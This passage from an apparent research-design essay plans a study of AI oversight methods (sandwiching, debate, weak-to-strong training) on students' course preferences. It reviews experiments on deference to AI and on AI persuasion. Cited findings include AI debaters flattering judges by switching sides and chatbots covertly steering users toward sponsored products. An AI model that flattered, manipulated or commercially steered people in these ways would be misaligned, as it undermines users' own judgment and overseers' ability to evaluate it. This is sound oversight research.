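In the first two of four experiments, participants then received full information about two candidates from the primary, the one they had voted for and a rival. When there were four candidates, the computer picked a rival whose views were close to those of the participant's choice. According to the Rutgers profile of Richard Lau, one of the researchers, the team encouraged people to switch, without embarrassment, if the new information justified it. About 70% kept their original vote, which the researchers counted as correct.

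The design is close to sandwiching without an AI system. The voter is first a weak supervisor of a confusing campaign and then the expert who judges the result. It also has the carry-over problem, since someone who keeps a vote may have found the right candidate the first time or may be reluctant to reverse a decision made minutes earlier. Encouraging people to switch reduces that reluctance but may push some to switch needlessly. The 70% could also be too high because a voter who would have preferred a third candidate, not included in the comparison, still counts as correct.

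The researchers also calculated each participant's correct vote without asking for a second verdict. They used the participant's political views, recorded before the campaign, and expert ratings of where the candidates stood. They counted a topic as important to a participant who had looked it up for at least two candidates. They then scored every candidate on the important topics and took the highest scorer as the correct choice. Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk report in *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (2008) that this measure agreed with voters' own verdicts more than 74% of the time.

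If the course study used a calculated answer key, students would not have to choose from the same pair twice. The experimenter could estimate what a student cares about from her considered choices in some pairs, then calculate what she should prefer in others. But if the calculation disagrees with her own verdict a quarter of the time, the experimenter has to decide which to believe. Lau and colleagues think voters' own verdicts are easier to justify, and used calculated ones mainly because voters' own take so much time to collect.

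Using the calculated measure, Redlawsk and Lau (2005) found in *Toward a Procedurally Plausible Model of the Vote Choice* that voters who tried to learn as much as possible about every candidate were usually the least likely to vote correctly. These voters were under time pressure and had chosen their own strategies, so the result doesn't show that full information harms an unhurried reader, but it is a good reason to give students one page per course rather than the whole catalogue. Lau and Redlawsk also found in the 2001 article that shortcuts, such as relying on party labels and endorsements, made politically sophisticated voters about 20% more likely to vote correctly and unsophisticated ones almost 21% less likely. An AI system's recommendation is also a shortcut, so the experimenter should report results separately for people who know a subject area well and people who are new to it.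 An average could hide harm to the second group.

### Trials of patient decision aids

Medicine has many more experiments on helping people choose for themselves. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the options and their benefits and harms, and helps patients work out which of these matter most to them.

*Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review of medical evidence, covers 209 trials with 107,698 adults. Only 21 of the trials, with 9,377 people, supplied results on whether participants made an informed choice that matched their values. Those who received an aid were 1.75 times as likely to do so (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13), and the reviewers have moderate confidence in this finding. If 40% of patients made such a choice under usual care, the ratio would imply about 70% with an aid.

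These trials compare separate groups, so nobody has to make the same decision both with and without the aid. The problem is the answer key used to score the choices. Some scales, such as the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, require patients to know enough about the options as well as choose in line with their values. An aid can therefore raise the score by teaching people facts, even if it does nothing to help them match a choice to their values. Cochrane found that aids raised knowledge scores by 11.9 points out of 100 but made no difference to regret.

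*Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (2024), a trial of an aid for people choosing between surgery and a precise form of radiotherapy, shows how much the result depends on how researchers define a match. For some participants, the researchers inferred which treatment each person should prefer from the feature that person ranked most important, or from the second if a high chance of survival came first. They then compared this with the treatment the person said they would choose. The aid did better on this measure, which the researchers devised after collecting the data, but it did not make people feel clearer about their values or less conflicted.

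The same rule would fail for the student in the specification. She values conversation practice most, so the rule would predict Spanish, but bookkeeping has the higher total once she has the facts. A key based on her top-ranked feature would mark her considered choice as a mistake.

An aid can also teach people to satisfy the measure. *Clarifying Values* (2021), a systematic review, found that the most promising methods score each option against a person's stated values. The reviewers say these methods may do well because they show people how well each option fits those values, which is nearly what researchers measure afterwards. If an AI system asked the student to rate five features and then displayed the course with the highest total, a key calculated from the same ratings would be bound to favour that course.

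Some decisions leave little room for any method to help. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* includes only one trial that measured whether people's choices were consistent with their values. They were for 94.2% of people with a digital aid and 92.7% of people without one, a difference that could easily be chance. The course study therefore needs a pilot to check that unaided choices score well below the maximum. Otherwise, a good method and a useless one will get nearly the same score.

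### Growing more confident in a wrong answer

The sandwiching results from 2022 looked encouraging because people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that part of the gain came from many participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model.

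Participants can score well without any real oversight by answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest. If a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the model is right on 66% of the others, the combined score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.66, or 76%, even though the person has not evaluated any arguments. The advantage over the model alone disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. This explanation does not cover the reading comprehension task, where people and the model may have had different skills to contribute.

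Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer unaided, about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly before the conversation and 71% after it, but the model alone answered 75% correctly. Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these did not improve their overall accuracy, although they did better than the others on questions the model got wrong.

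The second experiment gave people far more opportunity to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions. For each one, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the same model. The two groups scored 73% and 74%, close to the model's own 75%. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, even when they earned a $15 bonus for every correct answer, though they moved toward wrong answers less than toward right ones.

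Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so this is only weak evidence that seeing the answers held the best participants back. Both experiments used models from 2023 and simple methods, and Recchia and colleagues warn against concluding much from the results about other forms of oversight.

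The researchers could detect the problem because they knew which answers were wrong. In the course study, a student might see a recommendation for bookkeeping, spend a week noticing reasons in its favour, and then choose it with great confidence. Her considered choice would go into the answer key, so the recommendation would count as correct.

Suppose that in 75% of pairs, the AI system recommends the course that students would have chosen without it. If students come to prefer the recommended course in half of the other pairs, the system will score 87.5% against the key. If they do so in all of them, it will score 100%. Confirmation bias lowers people's scores against a factual key, but here it raises the score of the method that caused it. Neither asking students how sure they are nor retesting them would expose the error, because they would be sincerely and consistently confident.

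The group without AI contact is the main protection, since its considered choices would match the recommendations only 75% of the time. The comparison may be imperfect, though. Recchia and colleagues warn of "implicit consultancy", in which people who can guess what an AI system would claim are influenced without hearing it. A student who assumes that any AI system would favour the course with better job prospects may lean toward bookkeeping, or away from it, without using one. After members of this group have made their choices, the experimenter can ask them to guess the recommendations and check whether the guesses and choices are related.

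### How much of the gap the AI system closes

Suppose the study finds that unaided choices match the considered ones 62% of the time and assisted choices match them 73% of the time. The retest put the ceiling at 89%. The share of the gap that the AI system closes is:

Share closed = (assisted − unaided) / (ceiling − unaided) = (73 − 62) / (89 − 62) = 11 / 27, or about 41%

With 2,000 choices in each condition, sampling error alone gives a range of about 32% to 49%. The range is wider if each participant's choices are correlated. The calculation's assumptions matter more than the sampling error.

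| Assumption | Calculation | Share closed |
|---|---|---|
| The key is perfectly reliable | 11 / 38 | 29% |
| Errors in the key are equally likely in every pair | 11 / 27 | 41% |
| Participants have firm preferences in some pairs and choose at random in the rest | 11 / 18 | 61% |
| Errors are equally likely, and 8 points of the assisted score are carry-over | 3 / 27 | 11% |

The last row uses the 8-point assignment gap from the second pilot. It assumes that whenever the advice changed a considered choice, the student had also followed that advice in the assisted round. The unaided score may also include carry-over, because people tend to repeat their own earlier choices, and removing this carry-over would raise the share again. The experimenter should publish the 41% with the assignment gap measured in the study. If the gap is as large as 8 points, the result is too uncertain to support a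 claim that the method works.

The experimenter should also compare the assisted choices with simple deference, in which participants keep the snap judgments they are sure of and otherwise accept the AI system's opening recommendation. Participants rate how sure they are of their snap judgments to make this comparison possible. Suppose they are sure in 40% of the assisted pairs, and those snap judgments match the key 80% of the time. In the other 60%, the opening recommendation matches it 65% of the time. Simple deference would score 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.65, or 71%, and the conversation with the AI system would have added only 2 points to that.

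Deference is a less obvious failure here than on exam questions. A more capable model will eventually match a participant's knowledge of law and medicine, but it can't look up how much she cares about her free evenings, so the choices she is sure of may remain useful for longer. In the pairs where she is unsure, though, she has the least basis for rejecting bad advice and is probably most likely to carry it into her considered choice.

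## Running debate on questions about what the judge wants

In a debate on an exam question, the debaters know more than the judge about everything that matters. When a student judges a debate about which course she wants, the debaters can quote the class times, the homework and past students' reviews, but she knows things they don't, such as how tired she is on Tuesday evenings and whether she enjoyed French at school. Their arguments may also change what she wants, whereas when two programs debated a handwritten digit, nothing they revealed could change the digit.

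In one version of the holiday debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a debater objects that Bali is far too hot, and the other debater replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. That reply is a claim about the judge that only the judge can check. The example assumes an assistant that already knows people's values. In the course study, a debater who tells a student that she has always wanted to speak Spanish may be guessing, and the student may start to believe it because it sounds right.

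Irving and Askell also argue that one short debate can stand in for many. If strong debaters choose the lines of argument most likely to win, and Bali wins, then other debates would probably have ended with Bali too. This works only if the judge's wants stay the same whichever line the debaters take. If the student would want bookkeeping after a debate that opens with job prospects, but Spanish after one that opens with travel, the result depends on which debate she hears.

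### Which requirements still hold

Irving and Askell's nine requirements for a debate task fare unevenly when the judge chooses for herself.

| Requirement | When the judge chooses for herself |
|---|---|
| Experimenters know the true answer | Fails. Her later choice has to stand in for it. |
| The false answer is plausible | Becomes a requirement that she could reasonably want either course. |
| Debaters know more than the judge | Holds for the courses, fails for her wants. |
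| A full proof is longer than the debate | No proof exists, but two course pages might fit and leave little to debate. |
| The judge can check some facts | Holds. She has the catalogue, and her own memory for claims about her. |
| Liars do not give themselves away | Matters less, because both debaters can argue honestly. |
| Enough questions, judges and debaters | Harder. Each question has only one qualified judge. |
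| A known bias (optional) | Holds. A debate could open with salary figures, for example. |
| A realistic task (ideally) | Holds easily. |

The change in the sixth row affects the case for debate, which is supposed to work because lying is harder than refuting a lie. Here both debaters can tell the truth, one about the conversation practice in Spanish and the other about the bookkeeping certificate. One of them might still mislead the student through emphasis, and nobody has shown that this is harder than correcting it. An opponent does help with omissions. If the debater for Spanish leaves out the second evening, the debater for bookkeeping has a good reason to mention it.

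The split in the third row suggests where any benefit would come from. In experiments with AI judges, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Debaters in the course study have that advantage on class times but not on what the student cares about. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the facts, which a printed page could supply more easily.

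The shortage of judges limits what an experimenter can average. Fifty students who judge the same debate about Spanish and bookkeeping are answering fifty different questions, because each is judging what they themselves want. Their verdicts can't be combined into one answer, as fifty verdicts on an exam question can.

### What existing debates can show about preferences

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on questions without known answers. They started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 that each of four AI models answered consistently even when the question was reworded. Before some of the debates, they gave a model a description of the judge, written to clash with the model's usual answer, and let it choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side that would suit the judge, but rarely switched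 without a description.

Choosing the side that the judge already favours is a form of flattery on a factual question. But when the question is which evening course to take, a good adviser would look for the one that suits the judge. The descriptions, however, covered the judge's existing leanings, which may differ from what the judge would want on reflection, so a coin toss should decide which debater argues for which course.

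Because nobody could mark the verdicts right or wrong, Carro and colleagues measured how often each debater won. Two results matter for designing a preference study. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. Debaters were also more persuasive when they defended the answer the same model had given before the debate, so an AI that leans toward bookkeeping may argue better for it.

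The judge in these experiments was another AI model. Across repeated trials of the same question, it picked the same side about 78% of the time in consultancy and about 85% in debate, which suggests that its initial leaning mattered more than the arguments. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with five models on questions that divide people, including matters of taste such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded. The models were often neutral when they answered directly but tended to take sides as judges or debaters, and debate judges tended to keep their initial position. An AI judge's verdict can't replace a student's, because only the student would have to give up their evenings.

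For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans with strong opinions on COVID-19 to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade masks block less than surgical ones. Half the judges held mainstream views and half held sceptical ones. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers chose 51 of the 68 judges for the later debate sessions partly for how thoughtfully they had taken part in consultancy.

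In 223 consultancy sessions, the consultant argued against the participant's first answer, and participants changed their answer in about 133 of them. Because the researchers knew the facts, they could tell that participants corrected a mistake in about 62 of those sessions and gave up a correct answer in about 71. A study of preferences has no answer key, so the experimenter could not tell which changes were corrections.

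In the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. The researchers balanced each group so that about half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, and they didn't tell the debaters about these beliefs. In the sessions that included a debate between AI systems, judgments were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. The researchers again needed known answers to discover this link between confidence and accuracy, and a student can be just as confident in a choice that a debater talked her into.

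Both human studies support using debate for the factual part of a preference. If a student wrongly believes that Spanish meets once a week, a debate will probably help her discover the mistake. Neither study tested whether debate helps people weigh an evening against a certificate. An experimenter who doesn't know the right answer can't tell whether a shift of 16 points toward Spanish is an improvement.

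### How much AI systems persuade, and for how long

The AI debaters will be persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most about British policy questions. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the human debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours.

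The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters given extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

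Such a conversation works only if people actually have it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, it argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the subject had never come up for 40% of that group. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no version of the question. A debate resembles the openly persuasive conversation because it presents the arguments directly to the judge, although it also includes an opponent.

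Several teams have checked how long the effects last. Velez and colleagues ran a side test in which the chatbot praised social media. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) followed up on conversations about British politics. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) aimed to make 400 people more aware that they might be wrong.

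| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect left |
|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable* | 14 days | All of it |
| Velez and colleagues, social media test | Three weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Five to ten months | 14% |

The rows cover different subjects and measures, so they do not form a single forgetting curve. But they suggest that much of a debate's effect will remain a week later, when the course study collects its answer key. Waiting most of a year would remove more of the effect, but participants would drop out and their circumstances would change in the meantime. Collecting the key before term starts, as the specification requires, also keeps the effect of receiving a course out of the key.

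### A debate experiment with unequal debaters

Since waiting won't make the key independent of the debate, the experimenter should measure how much the debate changed it. One way is to make one debater stronger and randomise which course that debater defends. The study's 400 participants form two debate groups of 200, and the experimenter recruits another 600 people for three comparison groups.

1. **Prior view.** Everyone chooses between the courses without help and rates how sure they are from 0 to 100. The debaters don't see these answers.
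2. **Random assignment.** In the first debate group, the stronger debater argues for Spanish. In the second, it argues for bookkeeping. Two consultancy groups hear a single AI system argue for Spanish or for bookkeeping, and may question it. The last group gets the course pages and no arguments.
3. **Unequal debaters.** The same model plays both sides, but the stronger debater may write 300 words per turn and the weaker one only 50. Neither may invent facts. Hackenburg and colleagues limited length and speed together, so a pilot should check that a limit on length is enough to make a debater less persuasive.
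4. **Simultaneous turns.** Both debaters write each of three statements before seeing the other's, which removes the advantage of replying last. Half of the participants read the case for Spanish first. They can question either debater between turns.
5. **First verdict.** Participants choose again straight after the debate, the consultancy or the reading.
6. **Answer key.** A week later, everyone makes their considered choices under the full specification, without the AI system. By then all five groups have read the same pages and the same short case for each course.

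Suppose the considered choices for this pair come out as follows.

| Group | Chose Spanish a week later |
|---|---|
| Debate, stronger debater for Spanish | 62% |
| Debate, stronger debater for bookkeeping | 48% |
| Consultancy for Spanish | 68% |
| Consultancy for bookkeeping | 42% |
| Plain information | 52% |

The assignment gap between the two debate groups is 62 − 48, or 14 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is:

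14 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 200) = 14 ± 9.7

That gives a range of about 4 to 24 points. The groups differed only in which course had the stronger debater, so the debate influenced the answer key. After correcting for unreliable answers, the 14 points would correspond to a shift of about 18 points in stable preferences.

As with the effect of receiving a course, the gap alone does not show which group the debate misled. If 48% of people would have chosen Spanish after a perfectly balanced debate, only the stronger debater for Spanish misled people. If 62% would have, only the stronger debater for bookkeeping did. If 55% would have, each group is off by 7 points.

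The plain-information group narrows this down somewhat. Compared with its 52%, the stronger debater for Spanish moved people by 10 points and the stronger debater for bookkeeping moved them by 4, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. But 52% is only the result without debaters, and some of those who read the pages alone may have overlooked something that a good debater would have pointed out.

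The plain-information group also helps detect a bias that both debaters share. If the model argues better for bookkeeping whichever debater it plays, both debate groups will lean toward bookkeeping. The gap between them won't show this, but their average will differ from the plain-information figure. Here the average is 55%, and the 3-point difference could easily be chance.

### A score that needs no correct answer

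The experimenter can use the gap to score debate without settling which course anybody should take. The coin toss that gives one side a stronger advocate should not affect the judge's choice, since few people would want it to decide how they spend their evenings. A method that depends less on the toss is better in at least that respect.

The consultancy groups differ by 26 points, so hearing an opponent seems to reduce the influence of whoever argues best. The evidence from a single pair is weak, because the two gaps differ by 12 points with a margin of error of about 13. Averaging over ten pairs could reduce the margin to about 4 points if arguments about one pair do not carry over to the others.

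A small gap is not enough to recommend a method, because judges who ignored both debaters would have no gap and learn nothing. The experimenter should therefore also report how often judges found out they had a fact wrong, using the factual questions in the specification, and how often their first verdict matched their considered choice. If debate has a larger gap than plain information and corrects no more mistakes, the debaters have influenced the judges more without teaching them more.

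### Argument as reflection and argument as manipulation

It is reasonable to count the 14 points as part of reflection, because a considered preference is by definition a choice someone makes after hearing arguments. Irving and Askell expect people to give better answers when asked what they prefer "in light of" an argument than when asked directly. A student who hears a strong case for Spanish and a weak one for bookkeeping may learn something true about Spanish that the other group missed. On this view, both groups have reflected, though each has heard only some of the arguments.

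Evidence on why AI persuasion works gives this view some support. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had AI models argue with people about conspiracy theories the people believed, and removed possible causes of persuasion one at a time. The models were about as persuasive when told to inform people rather than persuade them, or when they sent one message instead of holding a conversation. They became substantially less persuasive only when the researchers told them not to use facts and arguments. So people seem to have responded to reasons. But those reasons were about what had happened, and a student can accept every fact about a certificate and still not care about it.

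The opposing view starts from the fact that a coin toss decided which course had the stronger debater. The toss had nothing to do with the student, yet it changed what at least 14% of participants went on to want. If an advertiser had paid for the stronger debater, most people would call the result manipulation, even though every sentence was true. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a simulated shopping assistant that steers customers by asking about the features on which a sponsored product does best. The customers answer truthfully, and the recommendation follows from their answers, but the assistant never asks about something they care about more.

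Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims persuades people better, and the choice between the two views depends partly on which is right. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given person. That would help the person reflect, since a student might need to hear 20 facts about Spanish before reaching the one she cares about. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, which would reward the debater for talking more. Or each claim may add a little weight, which could either help reflection or just reward talking, depending on whether the claims are relevant and true. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that studies almost never measure the psychological process behind persuasion.

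### Tests for telling them apart

How long a change lasts doesn't reliably show whether it came from reflection or manipulation, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, and a false impression can last for years if nobody corrects it. Some results do fit the idea that reflection lasts and manipulation wears off. The change in intellectual humility lasted for two weeks, and most of the change in political opinions faded. But in the policy conversations, 14% of the AI systems' effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect, and it would be odd to conclude that the AI systems' long lists of claims had made people more reflective.

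**Whether the change survives a warning.** If the student knows in advance that a debater wants to win her over, she can discount what it tells her. Costello and colleagues found that telling people about the AI model's aim did not weaken its effect, which fits their conclusion that the evidence persuaded people. But influence unrelated to evidence can also survive a warning. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which they had designated a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a chatbot promoted these titles, 61.2% of people picked one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page that listed them near the top. Adding a warning and a visible "Sponsored" label lowered the chatbot's figure only to 55.5%, a difference that could be chance.

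The most appealing test is whether the person endorses the change after learning how it came about, because it leaves the verdict with them. Salvi and colleagues came close to running this test. Participants first chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. The researchers then revealed which titles the system had promoted and let them choose again. In the groups persuaded by a chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points. Only 30% to 39% of each group had kept it at first, so roughly one in seven of them gave it up and the rest stood by their choice.

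Most of the influence would count as legitimate by this test, even though the researchers picked the sponsored titles at random. Perhaps many readers would have been happy with dozens of the books, so the chatbot did them no harm. Even so, a test is too easy if randomly chosen goals can pass it. It also relies on the judgment of someone who has already changed, like the person who becomes a vampire and is glad of it.

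Some people may fail the test even though their choice suits them. When the chatbot in the e-book study only listed sponsored titles first, it had little effect on what people picked, yet the share who kept their book still fell by 3.2 points after the disclosure. Annoyance at the experiment probably explains part of that drop. A student might likewise drop Spanish because she resents the unequal debate, even if Spanish suits her. The e-book study offered a dollar in place of the book, while the student needs to choose again between the same two courses.

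Random assignment allows a harder test, which is whether the gap closes when everyone has heard both strong cases. After recording the considered choices, the experimenter explains that a coin toss decided which course had the stronger debater. Participants then read the strong case they missed. Those who saw the 300-word statements for Spanish now read the 300-word statements for bookkeeping, and the other group does the reverse. Each group also reads the short statements the other group saw, so that everyone has the same material. Everyone then chooses again.

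At that point both groups have read the same statements in a different order. If 56% of the first group and 54% of the second now choose Spanish, the original gap came mostly from arguments that one group hadn't read, and the new choices make a better answer key than the old ones. If the figures are still 62% and 48%, the gap comes from which case people read first or from loyalty to a choice they had already made twice, since the content is now the same for both groups, and neither is a reason to prefer Spanish.

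This test avoids asking people to judge how they were influenced, which they seem to do badly. Salvi and colleagues found that fewer than one in four participants in the chatbot groups without labels noticed any promotion, even when the chatbot was actively steering them. However, a student may be too tired to read another set of statements properly and may keep an old preference out of boredom, which looks the same as keeping it out of loyalty. The experimenter can let a random subset of each group choose again without any new material, to see how much people change anyway. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on a single pair is again about 10 points, so the experimenter should judge the result on the average over all ten pairs.

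The test also cannot detect a slant that both debaters share. If both talk mainly about careers, because careers are easy to argue about, students who care most about a pleasant evening may shift toward bookkeeping in both groups. Irving and Askell warned that debate could amplify a judge's weaknesses as well as strengths, and two debaters competing for the same judge have the same incentive to appeal to those weaknesses. The experimenter can compare the final choices with those of the plain-information group and ask participants which considerations decided their choice. If the debaters raised a consideration that participants still care about after time away from the debate, that is some evidence of reflection.

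If the gap remains after everyone has heard both cases, the experimenter should leave the pair out of the main answer key and report it separately. Those students' choices depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, so the experiment has not established a single preference to score the debate against.

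## Running weak-to-strong training on one person's judgments

Participants in weak-to-strong training only supply judgments and never talk to the AI system, so it can't persuade them as a debater could. In a study of preferences, the experimenter tests whether a strong model can work out from a participant's hurried choices what she would choose on reflection.

### The closest existing experiment

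One of the tasks in the 2023 study by Burns and colleagues already used human preferences. To train ChatGPT, OpenAI had people compare replies to a conversation and mark the one they preferred. Burns and colleagues used these comparisons as the correct labels and tested how often the large model, trained on the small model's guesses, picked the reply people preferred.

This task gave the lowest performance gap recovered (PGR) of the three kinds they tried:

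| Task | PGR |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Often above 0.5 for the largest models |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were close in size |
| Preferences between chatbot replies | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

Two changes together raised the last figure to between 0.3 and 0.4. The researchers first trained the large model on the conversations and replies without any labels. They also stopped its later training at the point where it scored best on the correct labels. They called the second change "cheating" because nobody would have correct labels in the situation the experiment imitates.

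Each human label in this task records which reply a person picked when asked, not what they would prefer on reflection, and the researchers had no second, better-informed round of choices to check it against. Asking people to justify their picks would not have been enough, since people often defend choices they never made. The dataset also pools many people's comparisons, so a model trained on it learns what labellers tend to prefer, not what any one of them wants. The same kind of comparison trained the small model and scored the large one, so a shared bias would go unnoticed. For example, if hurried labellers favour long replies, a model that also favours them will score well.

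### Newer work on preference data

Wen and colleagues drew the chat-preference task, on which nine AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97, from two public collections of rated chatbot replies, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and added test questions from two other sources. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the programming results worse.

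The method that brought no clear gain in Anthropic's production training relies on the base model's own preference between two replies, and that preference was weak on the production data. The same could happen with the Spanish and bookkeeping pairs, because the pilot keeps only pairs where the facts don't settle the choice.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models on one preference dataset and tested them on others. Models that beat their weak supervisor on the original dataset sometimes fell below it on another with different questions and rating rules. Snap judgments and considered choices also come from different procedures, so a model that predicts snap judgments well may not predict considered choices well.

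Their results also show that PGR can be misleading when the ceiling is barely above the weak supervisor. In one setting, the two were about 0.26 percentage points apart. A method that beat the supervisor by 1.72 points got a PGR of 6.6, and one that scored 3.42 points below it got −13.2. The course study should therefore publish the three scores behind every PGR and decide in advance how large the gap must be, perhaps 5 points, before it calculates one.

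### Preferences that a model has no reason to expect

A strong model can improve on weak labels only by using what it already knows. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested how far that knowledge goes without human labels. The model labels a set of examples itself, and an algorithm searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another. The labels also must not contradict one another, for example by rating reply A above reply B and B above A.

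In one test, models had to pick which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless. Models trained on these self-made labels were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for models trained on human labels. The answer key was a majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from one person. Sincere disagreement with the majority counted as an error, so the self-made labels may have led to higher scores partly because they matched majority opinion more closely.

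The team also designed a task that the method should fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and in every pair they marked the poem containing the word "sun" as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than random guessing because nothing it had learned about good poetry favored poems that mention the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. Methods like this succeed when the model's expectations before training closely match whatever produced the data, and they do not closely match one person's unusual taste.

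Weak-to-strong training is less restricted, because a student's snap judgments contain some information about her tastes. But the poem test suggests that any further improvement would come from the model's expectations about what people want. A strong model can use its knowledge of a subject to correct the labels it is given for exam questions, but for evening courses it would correct them using those expectations. If a student picks Latin over Spanish, the model may treat her choice as a mistake only because most people would pick Spanish.

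### The design for the course study

The course study can replace the small model with the participant's own snap judgments:

1. **Pairs.** Each participant gets 30 pairs of courses, 20 for training and ten for testing. No course appears in both sets.
2. **Snap judgments.** Participants choose from all 30 pairs, with 20 seconds for each, after seeing only titles and one-line descriptions.
3. **Considered choices.** Starting a week later, they choose from all 30 pairs under the full specification. At five pairs a day, this takes six days.
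4. **Snap-trained model.** A strong model that can read the whole catalogue learns from the snap judgments on the 20 training pairs.
5. **Comparison model.** Another copy of the same model learns from the considered choices on the same 20 pairs. Its score serves as the ceiling.
6. **Scoring.** The experimenter compares the snap judgments and both models' predictions with the considered choices on the ten test pairs.

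The short descriptions limit what the snap-trained model can learn. The student doesn't know during her 20 seconds that Spanish meets twice a week, so her choice contains no information about how much she minds losing a second evening. The model can learn that she likes languages, but it has to rely on its predictions about people in general for how she feels about evenings.

The kind of mistakes in the snap judgments also matters. Burns and colleagues trained strong models on sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different mistakes. The models could largely ignore random mistakes and were much more accurate than their labels, but they tended to learn mistakes that followed a simple pattern. In an extreme version, each question included the weak model's answer, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

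A model can learn a participant's habit of always favouring the more exciting title more easily than it can learn their occasional misclicks, which are random. To check whether a model trained on snap judgments has copied a participant's mistakes, the experimenter can count how often it predicts the snap judgment on test pairs where the participant later changed their mind. The same count for a model trained without that participant's choices shows how often the predictions would match anyway.

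### How few labels one person can give

Thirty snap judgments take ten minutes, but 30 considered choices take at least two and a half hours. In 100 minutes, a student can therefore make either 300 snap judgments or at most 20 considered choices. Which set is more useful for training deserves a separate test. When measuring performance gap recovered (PGR), the model trained on snap judgments and the one trained on considered choices should learn from the same number of labels on the same pairs. Otherwise the result would reflect differences in both the quality and the number of labels.

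Ten test pairs are too few to calculate a PGR for one person. A single pair changes her score by 10 percentage points, and the gap between her snap judgments and the ceiling may be only 15 points. The experimenter therefore has to pool results across participants, and 400 participants give 4,000 test choices.

Twenty choices are also too few to train a separate model for each person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that separate models performed poorly. With fewer than ten answers per person, a model that combined shared patterns with a personal part improved predictions by 10% to 15% over one common model. The course study should likewise train one model on everyone's choices and represent each participant with a small set of adjustable numbers.

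Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, found further gains with real people's choices between chatbot replies. For people who had supplied 25 labels each, a shared model correctly predicted 80.3% of choices and a personalised model 83.0%. For Reddit summaries, with 100 labelled comparisons per person, the figures were 63.2% and 70.7%. Some of the improvement may not come from learning personal taste, because the personalised model also learned from unlabelled replies that the shared model did not have.

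### The average person as a baseline

A model can predict a student's choices well without learning anything about her. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) points out that the usual way of training on human comparisons in effect assumes a single user whose preferences match the average. A model trained this way will often predict a real student's choices correctly, because people's tastes overlap.

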